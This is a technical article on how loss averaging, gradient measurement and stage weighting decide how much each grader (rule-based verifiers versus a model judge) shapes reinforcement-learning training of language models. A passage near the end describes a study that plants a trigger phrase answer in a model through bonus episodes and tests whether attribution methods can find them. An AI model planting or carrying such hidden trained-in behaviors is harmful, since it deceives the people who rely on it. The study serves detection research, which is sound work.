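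The 9:1 ratio understates the program's influence. Suppose the judge's scores within a group have a standard deviation of 2 and half the predictions pass the check. The weighted standard deviations are then 1.8 for the judge and 1.25 for the check, which gives the program 41% of the weight. Without the scaling to 25, it would have 3%. The developers report that training converged stably with this reward. It was slow with a judge that chose between two predictions, and barely worked with one that guessed whether a prediction came from a real environment. Those comparisons changed what the judge had to decide, so they do not show how much the scaling of the check contributed.

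## How loss averaging weights long episodes

After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a chat episode in the example mix has the same typical advantage as a software episode. Every token carries its episode's advantage, but a software episode has 40,000 tokens and a chat episode has 1,000. How the training program averages the token losses determines whether the extra tokens give the software episode more influence. With the same rewards and advantages, this choice can move the judge's share from 50% to 5%.

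### Three ways to average

Suppose a batch has $N$ episodes, episode $i$ has $T_i$ tokens in the loss, and $\ell_{i,t}$ is the loss on its token $t$. The usual rules are

$$L_{\text{episode}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t}\ell_{i,t}, \qquad L_{\text{token}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i T_i}\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\ell_{i,t}, \qquad L_{\text{fixed}} = \frac{1}{N\,T_{\max}}\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\ell_{i,t}$$

The episode mean (`seq-mean-token-mean`) averages token losses within each episode and then over episodes. The token mean (`token-mean`) averages over all tokens at once. The fixed-length rule (`seq-mean-token-sum-norm`) adds up each episode's losses and divides by a constant, usually the maximum length $T_{\max}$. *ARLArena* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the names in parentheses, which also appear in training code.

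Lambert gives an example with two episodes. One has 5 tokens whose losses add up to 14, and the other has 10 tokens whose losses add up to 19. The episode mean is 2.35 and the token mean is 2.2. These values are close, but the weights behind them are not. With a maximum length of 20, they are:

| Rule | Each token, short episode | Each token, long episode | Whole short episode | Whole long episode |
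|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode mean | 1/10 | 1/20 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Token mean | 1/15 | 1/15 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Fixed length | 1/40 | 1/40 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

The token mean and the fixed-length rule both give the long episode twice the weight of the short one, so they produce the same grader shares within a batch. Over a whole run the shares can differ, because a token mean puts less weight on each token when a batch has many long episodes, while dividing by a true constant keeps that weight the same. In the training library verl, the fixed-length rule divides by the width of the current loss mask unless the user sets a constant, and verl's *Trainer Interface* recommends setting one for consistency.

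### Inside the group or across the batch

For grader shares, it matters most whether a token mean covers one group or the whole batch. With $M$ groups, the two versions are

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{g=1}^{M}\frac{\sum_{i \in g}\sum_t \ell_{i,t}}{\sum_{i \in g} T_i} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\sum_{g=1}^{M}\sum_{i \in g}\sum_t \ell_{i,t}}{\sum_{g=1}^{M}\sum_{i \in g} T_i}$$

In the group version, every group has a weight of $1/M$, so long episodes outweigh short ones only within their own group. In the batch version, a software group with 640,000 tokens has 40 times the weight of a chat group with 16,000.

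The equation in *DAPO*, the paper most responsible for the popularity of token means, is the group version. It divides by the total number of tokens in the $G$ responses to one question, then averages over questions. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, interprets the equation the same way and calls the rule "group length normalization".

Common training code implements the batch version. The loss function in verl takes the number of valid tokens in the global batch as an input. NVIDIA's *Loss functions in NeMo RL* gives an example with 10 valid tokens in one part of a batch and 6 in another, and divides the losses in both parts by 16. DAPO's training system is built on verl, so its run may have used a batch-wide mean despite the equation.

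Training programs often process a batch in several parts and add up the gradients before updating the model. Some code averages the loss over the tokens of each part instead of over the whole accumulated batch. TRL's DAPO-style loss does this, according to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*. *Gazal-R1* (2025), a report on a medical reasoning model, mentions slight variations with local batch size for the same reason.

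In a mixed run, the way the batch is split into parts may greatly change each grader's share. If each part held a single episode, the token mean would become an episode mean, and the judge's share in the example mix would be 50%. With four randomly chosen episodes per part it would be about 15%, and with the whole batch in one part it would be 5.1%. A developer who moved the run to machines with more memory could shift the balance between graders without changing the training recipe.

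The same algorithm name can also refer to different ways of averaging the loss. The `grpo` option in Swift's *Loss Types* averages within each episode first, as the original GRPO does, while the baseline that Wang and colleagues call GRPO uses a token mean.

### Coefficient shares of the example mix

The coefficient share adds up the absolute weights that the loss puts on tokens. If $w_i$ is the averaging weight of each token in episode $i$, the share of grader type $k$ is

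$$\text{share}_k = \frac{\sum_{i:\,c(i)=k} T_i\, w_i\, |A_i|}{\sum_{i} T_i\, w_i\, |A_i|}$$

Counting one episode per group, the 60 useful groups in the example mix have 160,000 math tokens, 400,000 software tokens and 30,000 chat tokens. With the typical advantages from the previous section, the judge's shares are:

| Averaging rule | Advantages divided by the standard deviation | Centered advantages |
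|---|---|---|
| Episode mean | 50% | 16.7% |
| Token mean within each group | 50% | 16.7% |
| Token mean over the batch | 5.1% | 1.1% |
| Fixed length | 5.1% | 1.1% |

(If the chat scores follow a bell curve, averaging absolute advantages lowers 5.1% to 4.1% and 1.1% to 0.8%.)

The judge has 50% of the coefficient under GRPO as first published, which combines the episode mean with normalized advantages. Its share is 1.1% under Dr. GRPO, which combines the fixed-length rule with centered advantages, even though both algorithms would train on the same episodes with the same scores. Most of the weight that chat loses goes to software, whose 10 groups have 17% of the coefficient under GRPO and 71% under Dr. GRPO.

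The first two rows agree only because all episodes of a task have the same length in the example mix. When lengths vary within a group, a group-level token mean gives longer episodes more weight within the group without changing the group's total weight.

A "sequence" in the code may also be only part of an episode. Wang and colleagues split each agent episode into single turns before training, so their sequence mean gives an episode with 40 turns 40 times the weight of an episode with one. If each software episode in the example mix had 40 turns and each math and chat episode had one, the judge's share of the weight would be 6.7% instead of 50%.

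### The dispute over long episodes

The DAPO paper objects to the episode mean because it gives each token in a long response less weight. A model then learns too little from good long solutions, and training doesn't penalize bad ones enough. The paper reports overlong responses filled with gibberish and repetition, along with unhealthy growth in both response length and randomness. With a token-level loss, a pattern that raises or lowers the reward is encouraged or discouraged equally in short and long responses. Adding the token-level loss raised the score on the 2024 AIME only from 41% to 42%, though the paper also credits it with steadier training.

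*What Broke & Why* gives nearly the opposite diagnosis, that the token mean rewards length regardless of correctness. It recommends trying averaging by episode when length increases but accuracy stays flat. Neither account holds in general, because a token mean gives long episodes more weight whether their advantage is positive or negative. It should therefore discourage length when the long episodes are mostly wrong and encourage it when they are mostly right.

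Fan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *EviRover*, make this precise for agents. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to inspect images and search the web before locating or counting objects. Such an episode grows longer with every repeated search or failed attempt, and they see no reason to give it a larger update for that. In a group with centered advantages, the positive and negative advantages cancel out. Once each episode's length multiplies its advantage, what remains is

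$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} T_i A_i = N \operatorname{Cov}(T, A)$$

where $N$ is now the number of episodes in the group. If long episodes tend to score badly, this sum is negative, and the update puts more weight on lowering the probability of what the model wrote than on raising it. Long episodes need not fail more often for this to happen. It is enough that their failures carry larger advantages.

Fan and colleagues also calculate how far a token mean concentrates the update in a few episodes. The effective number of episodes is

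$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i T_i\right)^2}{\sum_i T_i^2} = \frac{N}{1 + \text{CV}^2}$$

where CV is the standard deviation of the lengths divided by their mean. Take a group with 15 episodes of 10,000 tokens and one of 100,000. The long episode gets 40% of the weight, and the 16 episodes count as about 5. Applied to the whole example mix, the formula reduces the 960 episodes in useful groups to about 320. This is a sound argument about weights, but Fan and colleagues back it with a derivation, not with a comparison of training runs, so it does not show how much performance a token mean costs.

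Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, did run the comparison. Their analysis of pass-or-fail rewards shows that a token mean weights the correct and incorrect sides of a group by their average lengths. If correct answers average 4,000 tokens and wrong ones 8,000, the wrong side gets two thirds of the weight instead of half. Their alternative takes a separate token mean on each side:

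$$L_{\text{balanced}} = \frac{k}{G}\cdot\frac{1}{N_+}\sum_{i \in S_+}\sum_t \ell_{i,t} \;+\; \frac{G-k}{G}\cdot\frac{1}{N_-}\sum_{i \in S_-}\sum_t \ell_{i,t}$$

Here $k$ of the $G$ episodes have positive advantages, $S_+$ and $S_-$ are the sets of episodes with positive and negative advantages, and $N_+$ and $N_-$ are their token counts. The two sets balance as they do under an episode mean, but every token within a set counts equally. Averaged over groups, this rule would leave the judge's share in the example mix at 50%.

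They trained two models on two sets of math problems for 500 steps with each rule. The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks, at its peak and at the last step:

| Model and training set | Episode mean | Token mean | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 35.8 → 34.5 | 36.0 → 33.6 | 36.3 → 34.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 49.5 → 44.8 | 48.8 → 43.6 | 49.3 → 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 34.1 → 31.7 | 35.4 → 32.9 | 34.2 → 33.2 |
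| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 48.1 → 46.1 | 48.4 → 43.5 | 48.8 → 46.4 |

The token mean reached a higher peak accuracy than the episode mean in three of the four settings, but it lost the most accuracy between peak and last step in all four. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to their response lengths. The larger model's lengths varied more, which favors a token mean, while the smaller model had a wider gap in length between right and wrong answers, which favors an episode mean.

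### What other training comparisons found

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, found that the better rule depends on what training the model has already had. They compared the pretrained version of Qwen3-8B with the version Qwen's developers had tuned to follow instructions. Token-level loss learned faster and reached higher accuracy on the pretrained version, especially on hard problems. On the tuned version, the episode mean did better on most datasets. They present these results as training curves, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

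For agents, the results vary by task. When Wang and colleagues replaced the token mean with a sequence mean in training a 4-billion-parameter model, its average score fell from 46.2 to 39.2:

| Task | Token mean | Sequence mean |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text), success | 62.4% | 72.6% |
| WebShop (online shopping), success | 57.7% | 51.3% |
| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzle), success | 83.9% | 68.7% |
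| AIME with tools, solved within four attempts | 50.0% | 27.6% |

They suggest that the math score fell so far because math responses ranged from brief solutions to very long ones. But because of the split into turns, the experiment compares equal weight per token with equal weight per turn. It provides little evidence about giving every episode equal weight, which Fan and colleagues recommend.

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) also favor token-level loss. On tool-assisted math with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it scored 3.95 points higher than sequence-level loss on the 2024 AIME and 3.86 points higher on the 2025 AIME. With a weaker Qwen2.5 model, the two performed about the same. These results could come from the averaging or from other differences between the two recipes. The sequence-level recipe measured probability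 changes over the whole response and clipped them at 0.0003 to 0.0004, while the token-level recipe measured them for each token and clipped them at 0.20 to 0.28.

None of these experiments combined verifiers with a model judge, so they are evidence about which rule trains a model better on tasks with checkable results, but not about how much weight chat should have relative to software. In the example mix, a developer who adopts a batch-wide token mean because it helps on math also cuts the judge's share by a factor of ten. To avoid this, the developer could take a separate token mean for each domain and set the weights between domains explicitly.

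### Tokens that drop out of the loss

The averaging formulas assume that every token of an episode contributes, but clipping and masking remove some tokens, and the fraction removed differs across graders. Ordinary clipping has a small effect on shares. The clipping rate was about 0.003 in the pretrained models that Liu and colleagues trained.

Rules that act on whole sequences can remove many more tokens. GSPO, a variant of GRPO, clips by the average probability change over a sequence, so it can drop thousands of tokens at once. Wang and colleagues tested a mask that discards sequences with negative advantages whose probability has fallen too far. Adding it to two methods that had become unstable raised success on ALFWorld from 54% to 79% for one and from 25% to 77% for the other. Because this mask removes only sequences with negative advantages, an analyst needs to count the remaining tokens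 separately by grader and by the sign of the advantage.

The public recipe for Nemotron 3 Nano masks episodes that reach the length limit. In DAPO's experiments, this masking raised the AIME score from 30% to 36%. Liu and colleagues found that it clearly helped at a limit of 8,000 tokens but made little difference at 20,000, where many of the cut-off responses were repetitive text that never ended.

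If such a mask removed a quarter of the software episodes in the example mix's useful groups, the judge's share under a batch-wide token mean would rise from 5.1% to 6.1%. Under a group-level token mean, it would stay at 50%, because the masked episodes' weight would shift to the remaining episodes in each software group.

DAPO later added a penalty for responses longer than 16,384 tokens, which grows with length and reaches its maximum at 20,480. The penalty raised the score from 38% to 41%. Unlike a mask, it keeps the tokens in the loss and changes their advantages.

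## Logging a run and measuring each grader's gradient contribution

An analyst can compute every share described so far from a table with one row per episode, but measuring gradients requires more data. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) splits the GRPO gradient into two factors, the advantages and the trajectory scores. An episode's trajectory score is the sum of the directions that make each of its tokens more likely. Advantages are easy to log because each is a single number, but a trajectory score has one component for every model parameter, so developers have to plan ahead to capture it or recompute it later.

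### What to record for each episode

The right-hand column shows a possible row for one chat episode from the example mix.

| Record | Example |
|---|---|
| Training stage, step, group and episode number | Main stage, step 412, group 83, episode 7 |
| Environment and task, with versions | Chat, task 2,107, version 3 |
| Grader type, exact version and settings | Model judge, with its model, prompt and rubric versions |
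| Raw reward, each part and its weight, any default value | Rubric score 0.62, weight 1, no default |
| Group size, mean and standard deviation | 16, 0.52, 0.10 |
| Advantage before and after scaling and clipping | 0.10 before, 1.0 after |
| Tokens generated, tokens in the loss, weight per token | 1,000, 1,000, 1/1,000 of the episode's weight |
| Dropped, masked or kept, with the rule, and the number of clipped tokens | Kept, 3 tokens clipped |

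The log needs rows for discarded episodes too, because nobody can work out the mix before filtering without them. It also needs the exact grader version, because a hosted judge can change while its name stays the same.

The advantage alone does not show which parts of the reward an episode earned. *GDPO* (2026) gives an example with two binary rewards and two episodes. If the second episode earns neither reward, GRPO's advantages are +1 and −1 whether the first episode earns one reward or both.

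Developers should also keep the text of at least a sample of episodes. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) studied which episodes teach a model a planted behavior, but the training logs contained hashes (short codes computed from the text) instead of the text. The study therefore had to analyze newly generated episodes rather than the ones that had trained the model.

Counting the episodes in a log can reveal corruption, because the total should equal the number of steps times the prompts per step times the group size. Nautiyal used this check and one for leftover checkpoints, and caught a run that had silently resumed from an interrupted attempt and mixed the records of both.

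### Three measures of gradient contribution

Let $g_k$ be the part of a batch's gradient that comes from grader $k$'s episodes, after the training program has applied the advantages and averaging weights. The total gradient is $g = \sum_k g_k$, with signs chosen so that a step along $g$ raises the reward. Three measures of grader $k$'s contribution are

$$\text{norm share}_k = \frac{\lVert g_k \rVert}{\sum_m \lVert g_m \rVert}, \qquad \text{projection share}_k = \frac{g_k \cdot g}{\lVert g \rVert^2}, \qquad \text{removal effect}_k = B(\theta_{\text{all}}) - B(\theta_{\text{without } k})$$

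The norm $\lVert g_k \rVert$ is the length of the vector. $B$ is any measurable behavior, such as the pass rate on a coding test, and the two $\theta$ are models trained with and without the grader.

Suppose a model has only two parameters and the verifier's gradient is (10, 0). The judge's gradient has length 5 in every row below, but its direction changes from row to row.

| Judge's gradient | Total | Judge's norm share | Judge's projection share | Verifier's projection share |
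|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | (14, 3) | 33% | 32% | 68% |
| (0, 5) | (10, 5) | 33% | 20% | 80% |
| (−4, 3) | (6, 3) | 33% | −33% | 133% |

The norm share ignores direction, so it stays the same even when the judge's and verifier's gradients oppose each other. Projection shares always add to 100%, but one can be negative. For a small step along the total gradient, $g_k \cdot g$ is also proportional to the change in grader $k$'s expected reward. In the last row, the update therefore slightly lowers the expected reward from the judge.

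The removal effect depends on the behavior, so a single percentage cannot express it. Suppose the first parameter controls how often the model's code passes tests and the second controls how polite it is. In the last row, the update changes the first parameter by 6 and the second by 3. Without the judge, the changes would be 10 and 0. The judge reduced the gain in coding by 4 and accounted for all of the gain in politeness.

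The projection share is the most useful of the three measures for questions about the direction of training. The norm share helps detect a grader whose gradient is large but mostly cancels against another's. Only the removal effect directly measures what a grader taught the model, but it takes by far the most compute.

### Cancellation within a group

The coefficient share adds up absolute weights, so it misses cancellation between episodes. Take two episodes with advantages of +1 and −1. If their trajectory scores are (5, 1) and (5, −1), the gradient is proportional to their difference, (0, 2). If the scores are (5, 1) and (−5, 1), the coefficients are the same but the difference is (10, 0), which is five times as long.

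*SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows that this holds for GRPO in general. Advantages within a group add up to zero, so the part the trajectory scores share cancels and only the differences between episodes remain. The spread of rewards sets only an upper limit on the gradient norm, as Mahrooghi and colleagues prove for pass-or-fail tasks, and the actual norm can be far smaller.

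Zhu and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model separately on math, science, coding and logic. The parameter changes from these runs were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.00001, compared with 0.1 or more for supervised fine-tuning. These were total changes over separate runs, so gradients within one mixed batch may not be perpendicular. If two graders' gradients are perpendicular, as in the middle row of the table, each grader's projection share equals its share of the squared norms, which is easier to measure.

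### Sampling noise

A gradient computed from a batch is a noisy estimate, and noise makes its norm too large on average. If $\hat g$ is the average of $n$ independent samples with true mean $g$ and covariance $\Sigma$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat g \rVert^2 = \lVert g \rVert^2 + \frac{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)}{n}$$

The trace $\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)$ adds up the variance over all parameters, so it can be very large for a language model. The error also inflates the measured squared norm more for graders with few episodes. Suppose two graders' true average gradients both have a squared norm of 4, and the trace is 50 for both. If the first grader has 50 groups and the second has 5, their measured squared norms will average 5 and 14.

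Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, remove this bias by splitting the batch in half and multiplying the two halves' gradients:

$$\widehat{\lVert g \rVert^2} = \hat g^{(1)} \cdot \hat g^{(2)}$$

The noise in one half is independent of the noise in the other, so it averages out. The estimate can be negative in a single step, and Wu and colleagues smooth it over many steps. In GRPO, each group should go entirely into one half, because its episodes share a mean and are not independent. The same method works for projection shares, with the grader's gradient taken from one half and the total gradient from the other.

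### The optimizer's rescaling

Most language-model training uses Adam or a similar optimizer, which keeps a running average of past gradients and divides each parameter's average by the typical recent size of that parameter's gradient. Parameters with small gradients therefore move more, relative to the size of their gradients, than parameters with large ones.

If the verifier's gradient is (10, 0) and the judge's is (0, 5), and the typical gradient sizes for the two parameters are 10 and 5, dividing by those sizes gives (1, 0) and (0, 1). The judge's projection share then rises from 20% to 50%. The effect would be weaker if both graders' gradients were spread over the same parameters. Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) acknowledge a similar gap in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, where the theory assumes plain gradient descent but the training runs use an adaptive optimizer.

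An analyst can account for the rescaling by keeping a separate running average of gradients for each grader and dividing each average by the optimizer's current scale. The results add up exactly to the update, apart from weight decay, which does not come from any grader. Because the scale depends on all the graders together, the results describe the actual update but don't show what it would have been without one of the graders.

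### Estimating shares on a sample of steps

Measuring gradients by grader adds little computation to a training step, because the program has to process every episode anyway. It can process all of one grader's episodes, record the gradient, and go on to the next grader. The loss weights must still come from the whole batch, because recalculating a token mean for each grader separately changes the quantity the analyst wants to measure.

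Memory is the larger problem. One 32-bit copy of the gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 32 gigabytes, and splitting the batch in half requires two copies per grader. Wu and colleagues saved memory and computation by measuring the gradient in only one of the model's many layers, the last attention block. In a 3-billion-parameter model, measurements from the first and middle blocks gave the same ordering of tasks but were noisier.

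Using a single block is riskier for projection shares, because their sign can depend on which block is measured. When Ding and colleagues trained a model on several domains at once, the gradients for math and question answering were close to perpendicular over the whole model, but they consistently conflicted in some modules and agreed in others.

Nautiyal compressed the whole gradient into 65,536 numbers with CountSketch, which adds each component to a randomly chosen slot with a random sign and approximately preserves inner products. An earlier version of the code kept only the first 65,536 parameters, which covered about 43 entries of the model's vocabulary and did not include the planted word.

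In a run of 1,000 steps, an analyst could draw five steps at random from each tenth of the run and measure those 50. The measurements should be added up before dividing:

$$\text{projection share}_k = \frac{\sum_t g_{k,t} \cdot g_t}{\sum_t g_t \cdot g_t}$$

Averaging the shares from individual steps would give far too much weight to steps where the total gradient is close to zero. If the learning rate varies, each step's terms should be multiplied by it. Resampling the 50 steps gives a margin of error for that run, but not for a repeat with a different random seed.

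### Gradient size across tasks

Wu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether coefficients are a good stand-in for gradients. They trained three instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion, using GRPO with 16 episodes per prompt. One set of runs combined programming, Countdown (building a target number from given ones), competition math from the MATH dataset, and FinQA (answering questions about financial tables). The other set combined three math datasets: DeepScaleR, MATH and basic arithmetic. Every task had the same chance of being drawn, regardless of dataset size.

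Gradient size varied widely between tasks. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the squared gradient norm was up to 15 times as large for programming as for MATH. Among the math datasets, it was up to 33 times as large for arithmetic as for the others. The norm itself was therefore up to about 5.7 times as large, so arithmetic in effect trained with a learning rate up to 5.7 times as high. This is surprising because arithmetic was the easiest task, and the trained models answered 96–99% of its test questions correctly.

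Larger gradients did not bring larger gains. Wu and colleagues measured the learning gain at a given step as the average reward over the following steps minus the average over the preceding ones. Programming had the largest gradients of the four tasks in the 7-billion-parameter model, but its gains were among the smallest. Arithmetic had the smallest gains of the math datasets in the second half of training. (In joint training, a task's reward can also rise because of what the model learns from other tasks, so these gains are not purely the effect of each task's own gradient.)

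They also tried drawing tasks with larger gradients more often, while giving every task at least a 10% chance. If gradient size indicated room for improvement, this should have raised average accuracy.

| Model | Four tasks, equal sampling | Four tasks, sampling by gradient | Math, equal sampling | Math, sampling by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4 | 50.5 | 63.3 | 64.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.6 | 46.1 | 55.6 | 55.2 |
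| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.0 | 60.5 | 69.7 | 66.0 |

Average accuracy fell in five of the six comparisons, though some of the differences are small. Wu and colleagues conclude only that gradient size is an unreliable guide to how much a model can still learn from a task. They do not claim that the method is always worse.

They offer a partial explanation from optimization theory. For a task with loss $f$ and lowest possible loss $f^*$, standard assumptions give

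$$2\mu \;\le\; \frac{\lVert \nabla f \rVert^2}{f - f^*} \;\le\; 2\beta$$

The constants $\mu$ and $\beta$ describe the shape of a task's loss and differ between tasks. Within one task, a larger gradient therefore tends to mean more room for improvement, but two tasks with equal room for improvement can have very different gradients.

The most important result for grader shares is that the gradient norm rose with the average absolute advantage within a task, but this relationship did not hold across tasks. FinQA had much larger gradients than MATH at the same advantage. Response length, average reward and prompt length did not explain the gap either. FinQA had the longest prompts in its set (about 1,160 tokens) and arithmetic had the shortest prompts in its own (about 105), yet both had large gradients.

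Coefficient shares therefore only approximate gradient contribution. Under GRPO with an episode mean, the judge in the example mix has 50% of the coefficient. If its gradients had one-fifteenth the squared norm of the verifiers' for the same coefficient, its norm share would be 21%. If they had 15 times the squared norm, its share would be 79%. This range is only illustrative, because Wu and colleagues used only tasks with rule-based rewards. Their results show how much gradients can differ between tasks with verifiers, but not whether a judge's gradients tend to be larger or smaller.

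### Removal tests and influence estimates

Gradient size does not show what a model learned, so the most direct test is to retrain without the grader. Nautiyal did this on a small scale, with groups of episodes instead of graders. A 1.5-billion-parameter model first learned from a few examples to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". GRPO training then gave a bonus to some of the episodes that contained this answer. Removing the bonus episodes lowered the rate of the answer by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing an equal number of random episodes changed nothing, so the effect did not come from having less data.

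In the first of these runs, the model still gave the planted answer about 65% of the time after the removal, because it had already learned that answer from the earlier examples. A removal test measures what a grader added to the model's starting point, and a behavior can persist without the grader that reinforced it.

Removing a grader usually means removing its tasks too, which makes it hard to separate the grader's effect from that of the prompts. Swapping the grader while keeping the tasks avoids this problem. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the same 5,000 math problems with either an answer checker or a reward model. Its score on the MATH500 benchmark rose from 71.6% to 79.8% with the checker and to 78.8% with the reward model, so most of the gain did not depend on which grader scored the answers. If they had instead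 removed the checker together with its problems, the whole gain would have appeared to come from the checker.

Retraining a large model for every grader is rarely affordable, so researchers use influence functions to estimate the effect of removal. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) describes them as a way to divide the change in an objective among the data points that caused it. In one simple version, grader $k$'s influence on a behavior $B$ is

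$$I_k(B) \approx \sum_t \eta_t\, \nabla B(\theta_t) \cdot g_{k,t}$$

where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at step $t$. A grader gets a high score if its gradients point in the direction that increases the behavior. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) uses approximate attribution of this kind to filter episodes out of PPO training.

Nautiyal tested whether such estimates could find the episodes with the bonus, and they did poorly. Their precision was 38–42%, against about 9% by chance, but ranking steps by gradient size alone reached 39–42%. Gradient size depends heavily on how many groups in a step have varying rewards, and the bonus created that variation. Among steps where the bonus was active, every method did about as well as random guessing.

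Computing a separate gradient for each episode gave inconclusive results. One checkpoint scored 0.62 with one set of generated episodes and 0.53 with another, where 0.5 is chance. But the gradient of the planted word alone pointed in the expected direction in all three runs when the target came from real responses containing the word. An artificial target, with the word placed at the start of a reply, gave a similarity that was near zero or negative.

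These tests used one small model and one planted word. An estimate for a whole grader pools thousands of episodes, so it may be more stable than an estimate for one episode. It still needs the same controls: a comparison with plain gradient size, several sets of generated episodes and more than one training run.

### Measurements by reward type

No study published by early December 2026 appears to have isolated the effect of grader type on gradients or influence. Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on equal amounts of math, graded by an answer checker, and chat, graded by a reward model, and compared the two gradients during training. The gradients often pointed in conflicting directions and differed in size. However, the two tasks also differed in their prompts and the kind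 of response they called for, so the comparison cannot separate the grader's effect from the task's.

Their remedy, gradient surgery, also changes grader shares. When two gradients conflict, it removes from each the component that opposes the other. In the earlier example, surgery changes the verifier's gradient from (10, 0) to (3.6, 4.8) and the judge's from (−4, 3) to (0, 3). The judge's projection share rises from −33% to 32%, so an analyst has to measure gradients after surgery. Applying surgery separately to each module raised the average benchmark score from 25.9 to 30.2 for Llama and from 40.4 to 44.9 for Qwen.

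Ding and colleagues also included a judged task, creative writing, alongside math, code and question answering. They describe the conflict between math and question answering most fully. Math accuracy fell from 66.5% to 59.9% after later training on question answering, even though the two tasks' gradients had been almost perpendicular over the whole model in joint training. Training on one task can therefore harm another even when the projection share shows almost no interaction between them.

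In *GoLongRL*, Lv, Mei and colleagues (2026) combined nine reward functions in one run, including exact match, ranking quality and word overlap with a reference summary. They argue that functions whose rewards vary more contribute disproportionately large gradients. All nine are rule-based, so their argument concerns differences among verifiers.

A cleaner experiment would need fairly few resources. Researchers could save a set of episodes, score each one with both a verifier and a judge, and compute the policy gradient from each set of scores. Each episode's log-probability gradient would be the same in both cases, so any difference between the two policy gradients would come from the graders.

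## Adding up grader shares across training stages

Many models go through several stages of reinforcement learning with different graders, and some then go through distillation, in which a model learns to match other models. Even with a reliable grader share for each stage, an analyst who wants one percentage for the whole pipeline has to choose a weight $W_s$ for each stage $s$:

$$\text{pipeline share}_k = \frac{\sum_s W_s \,\text{share}_{k,s}}{\sum_s W_s}$$

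Here $\text{share}_{k,s}$ is grader type $k$'s share within stage $s$, and it should be measured in the same unit as the weight. In the example mix, multiplying the judge's 30% share of episodes by a stage's token count would greatly overstate the number of tokens the judge graded.

### Five ways to weight a stage

Suppose a developer splits the example mix into two stages. The model trains for 100 steps on the 70 math and software groups (the verifier stage), then for 300 steps on the 30 chat groups (the judge stage). The judge has ten times as many parameters as the model and reads each response once. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one model's token probabilities are from another's, is 0.06 between the start and end of the verifier stage and 0.02 for the judge stage.

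| Weight | Verifier stage | Judge stage | Judge's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update steps | 100 | 300 | 75% |
| Episodes | 112,000 | 144,000 | 56% |
| Distance moved (KL) | 0.06 | 0.02 | 25% |
| Compute (relative) | 15.4 | 4.0 | 21% |
| Generated tokens | 1.92 billion | 144 million | 7% |

(The compute row assumes 2 operations per parameter to process a token and 6 more to train on it. It leaves out prompts and the cost of running tests.)

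The judge graded three times as many training steps as the verifiers did, but the verifiers graded 13 times as many tokens as the judge did. All five figures are correct for the same run.

Step counts are easy to find in published reports, but a step can change a model a lot or hardly at all. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a study of language models that pass text through the same layers repeatedly, describes four reinforcement learning runs with a low learning rate. After 94 to 421 steps, their KL divergence from the reference model was only about 0.0002, while a successful run reached 0.084.

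Weighting by distance avoids this problem. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) provide evidence in *RL's Razor* that KL divergence tracks a real effect of training. They fine-tuned models on new tasks and measured how much earlier ability the models lost. The KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, predicted this loss better than the size of the parameter changes. A curve based on KL alone explained 96% of the variation in the loss in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in language models.

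When KL divergence is used as a stage weight, though, splitting a stage in two can change its total weight. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change. If a stage moves the model in a straight line and has a KL divergence of 0.08, each half of the stage has a KL divergence of only 0.02. Treating the halves as separate stages would cut their combined weight from 0.08 to 0.04. Taking square roots before computing the shares fixes this for straight-line movement, and it raises the judge's share in the table from 25% to 37%. It does not help when one stage undoes another, because both stages still get weight even if the model ends up where it began.

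The result also depends on the text used for the measurement, since a chat stage may hardly change how the model solves equations. *What Broke & Why* recommends measuring drift on a fixed batch of neutral text. It also warns that a higher value means only that the model changed more, and that runs can be compared only at the same training step. This is rarely possible for stages of different lengths.

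If supervised fine-tuning counts as a stage, it may account for most of the distance the parameters move. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on math solutions and then applied reinforcement learning, which changed the parameters far less than the supervised stage had. When they made 32 passes over the supervised data instead of 2, the gradients during reinforcement learning were larger, but the parameters moved less and the reward improved less. Adding up gradient norms is therefore not a safe substitute for measuring how far the parameters moved.

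In *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) avoid choosing a weight by estimating, without retraining, how much each stage changed the model's behavior (its removal effect). Their method takes the parameter change from each step, calculates how later steps would have carried that change forward, and multiplies the result by the gradient of the behavior in the final model. For models that classify faces, comments and chest X-rays, the correlation between these estimates and the results of actual retraining ranged from 0.55 to 0.98, depending on the dataset and the stage.

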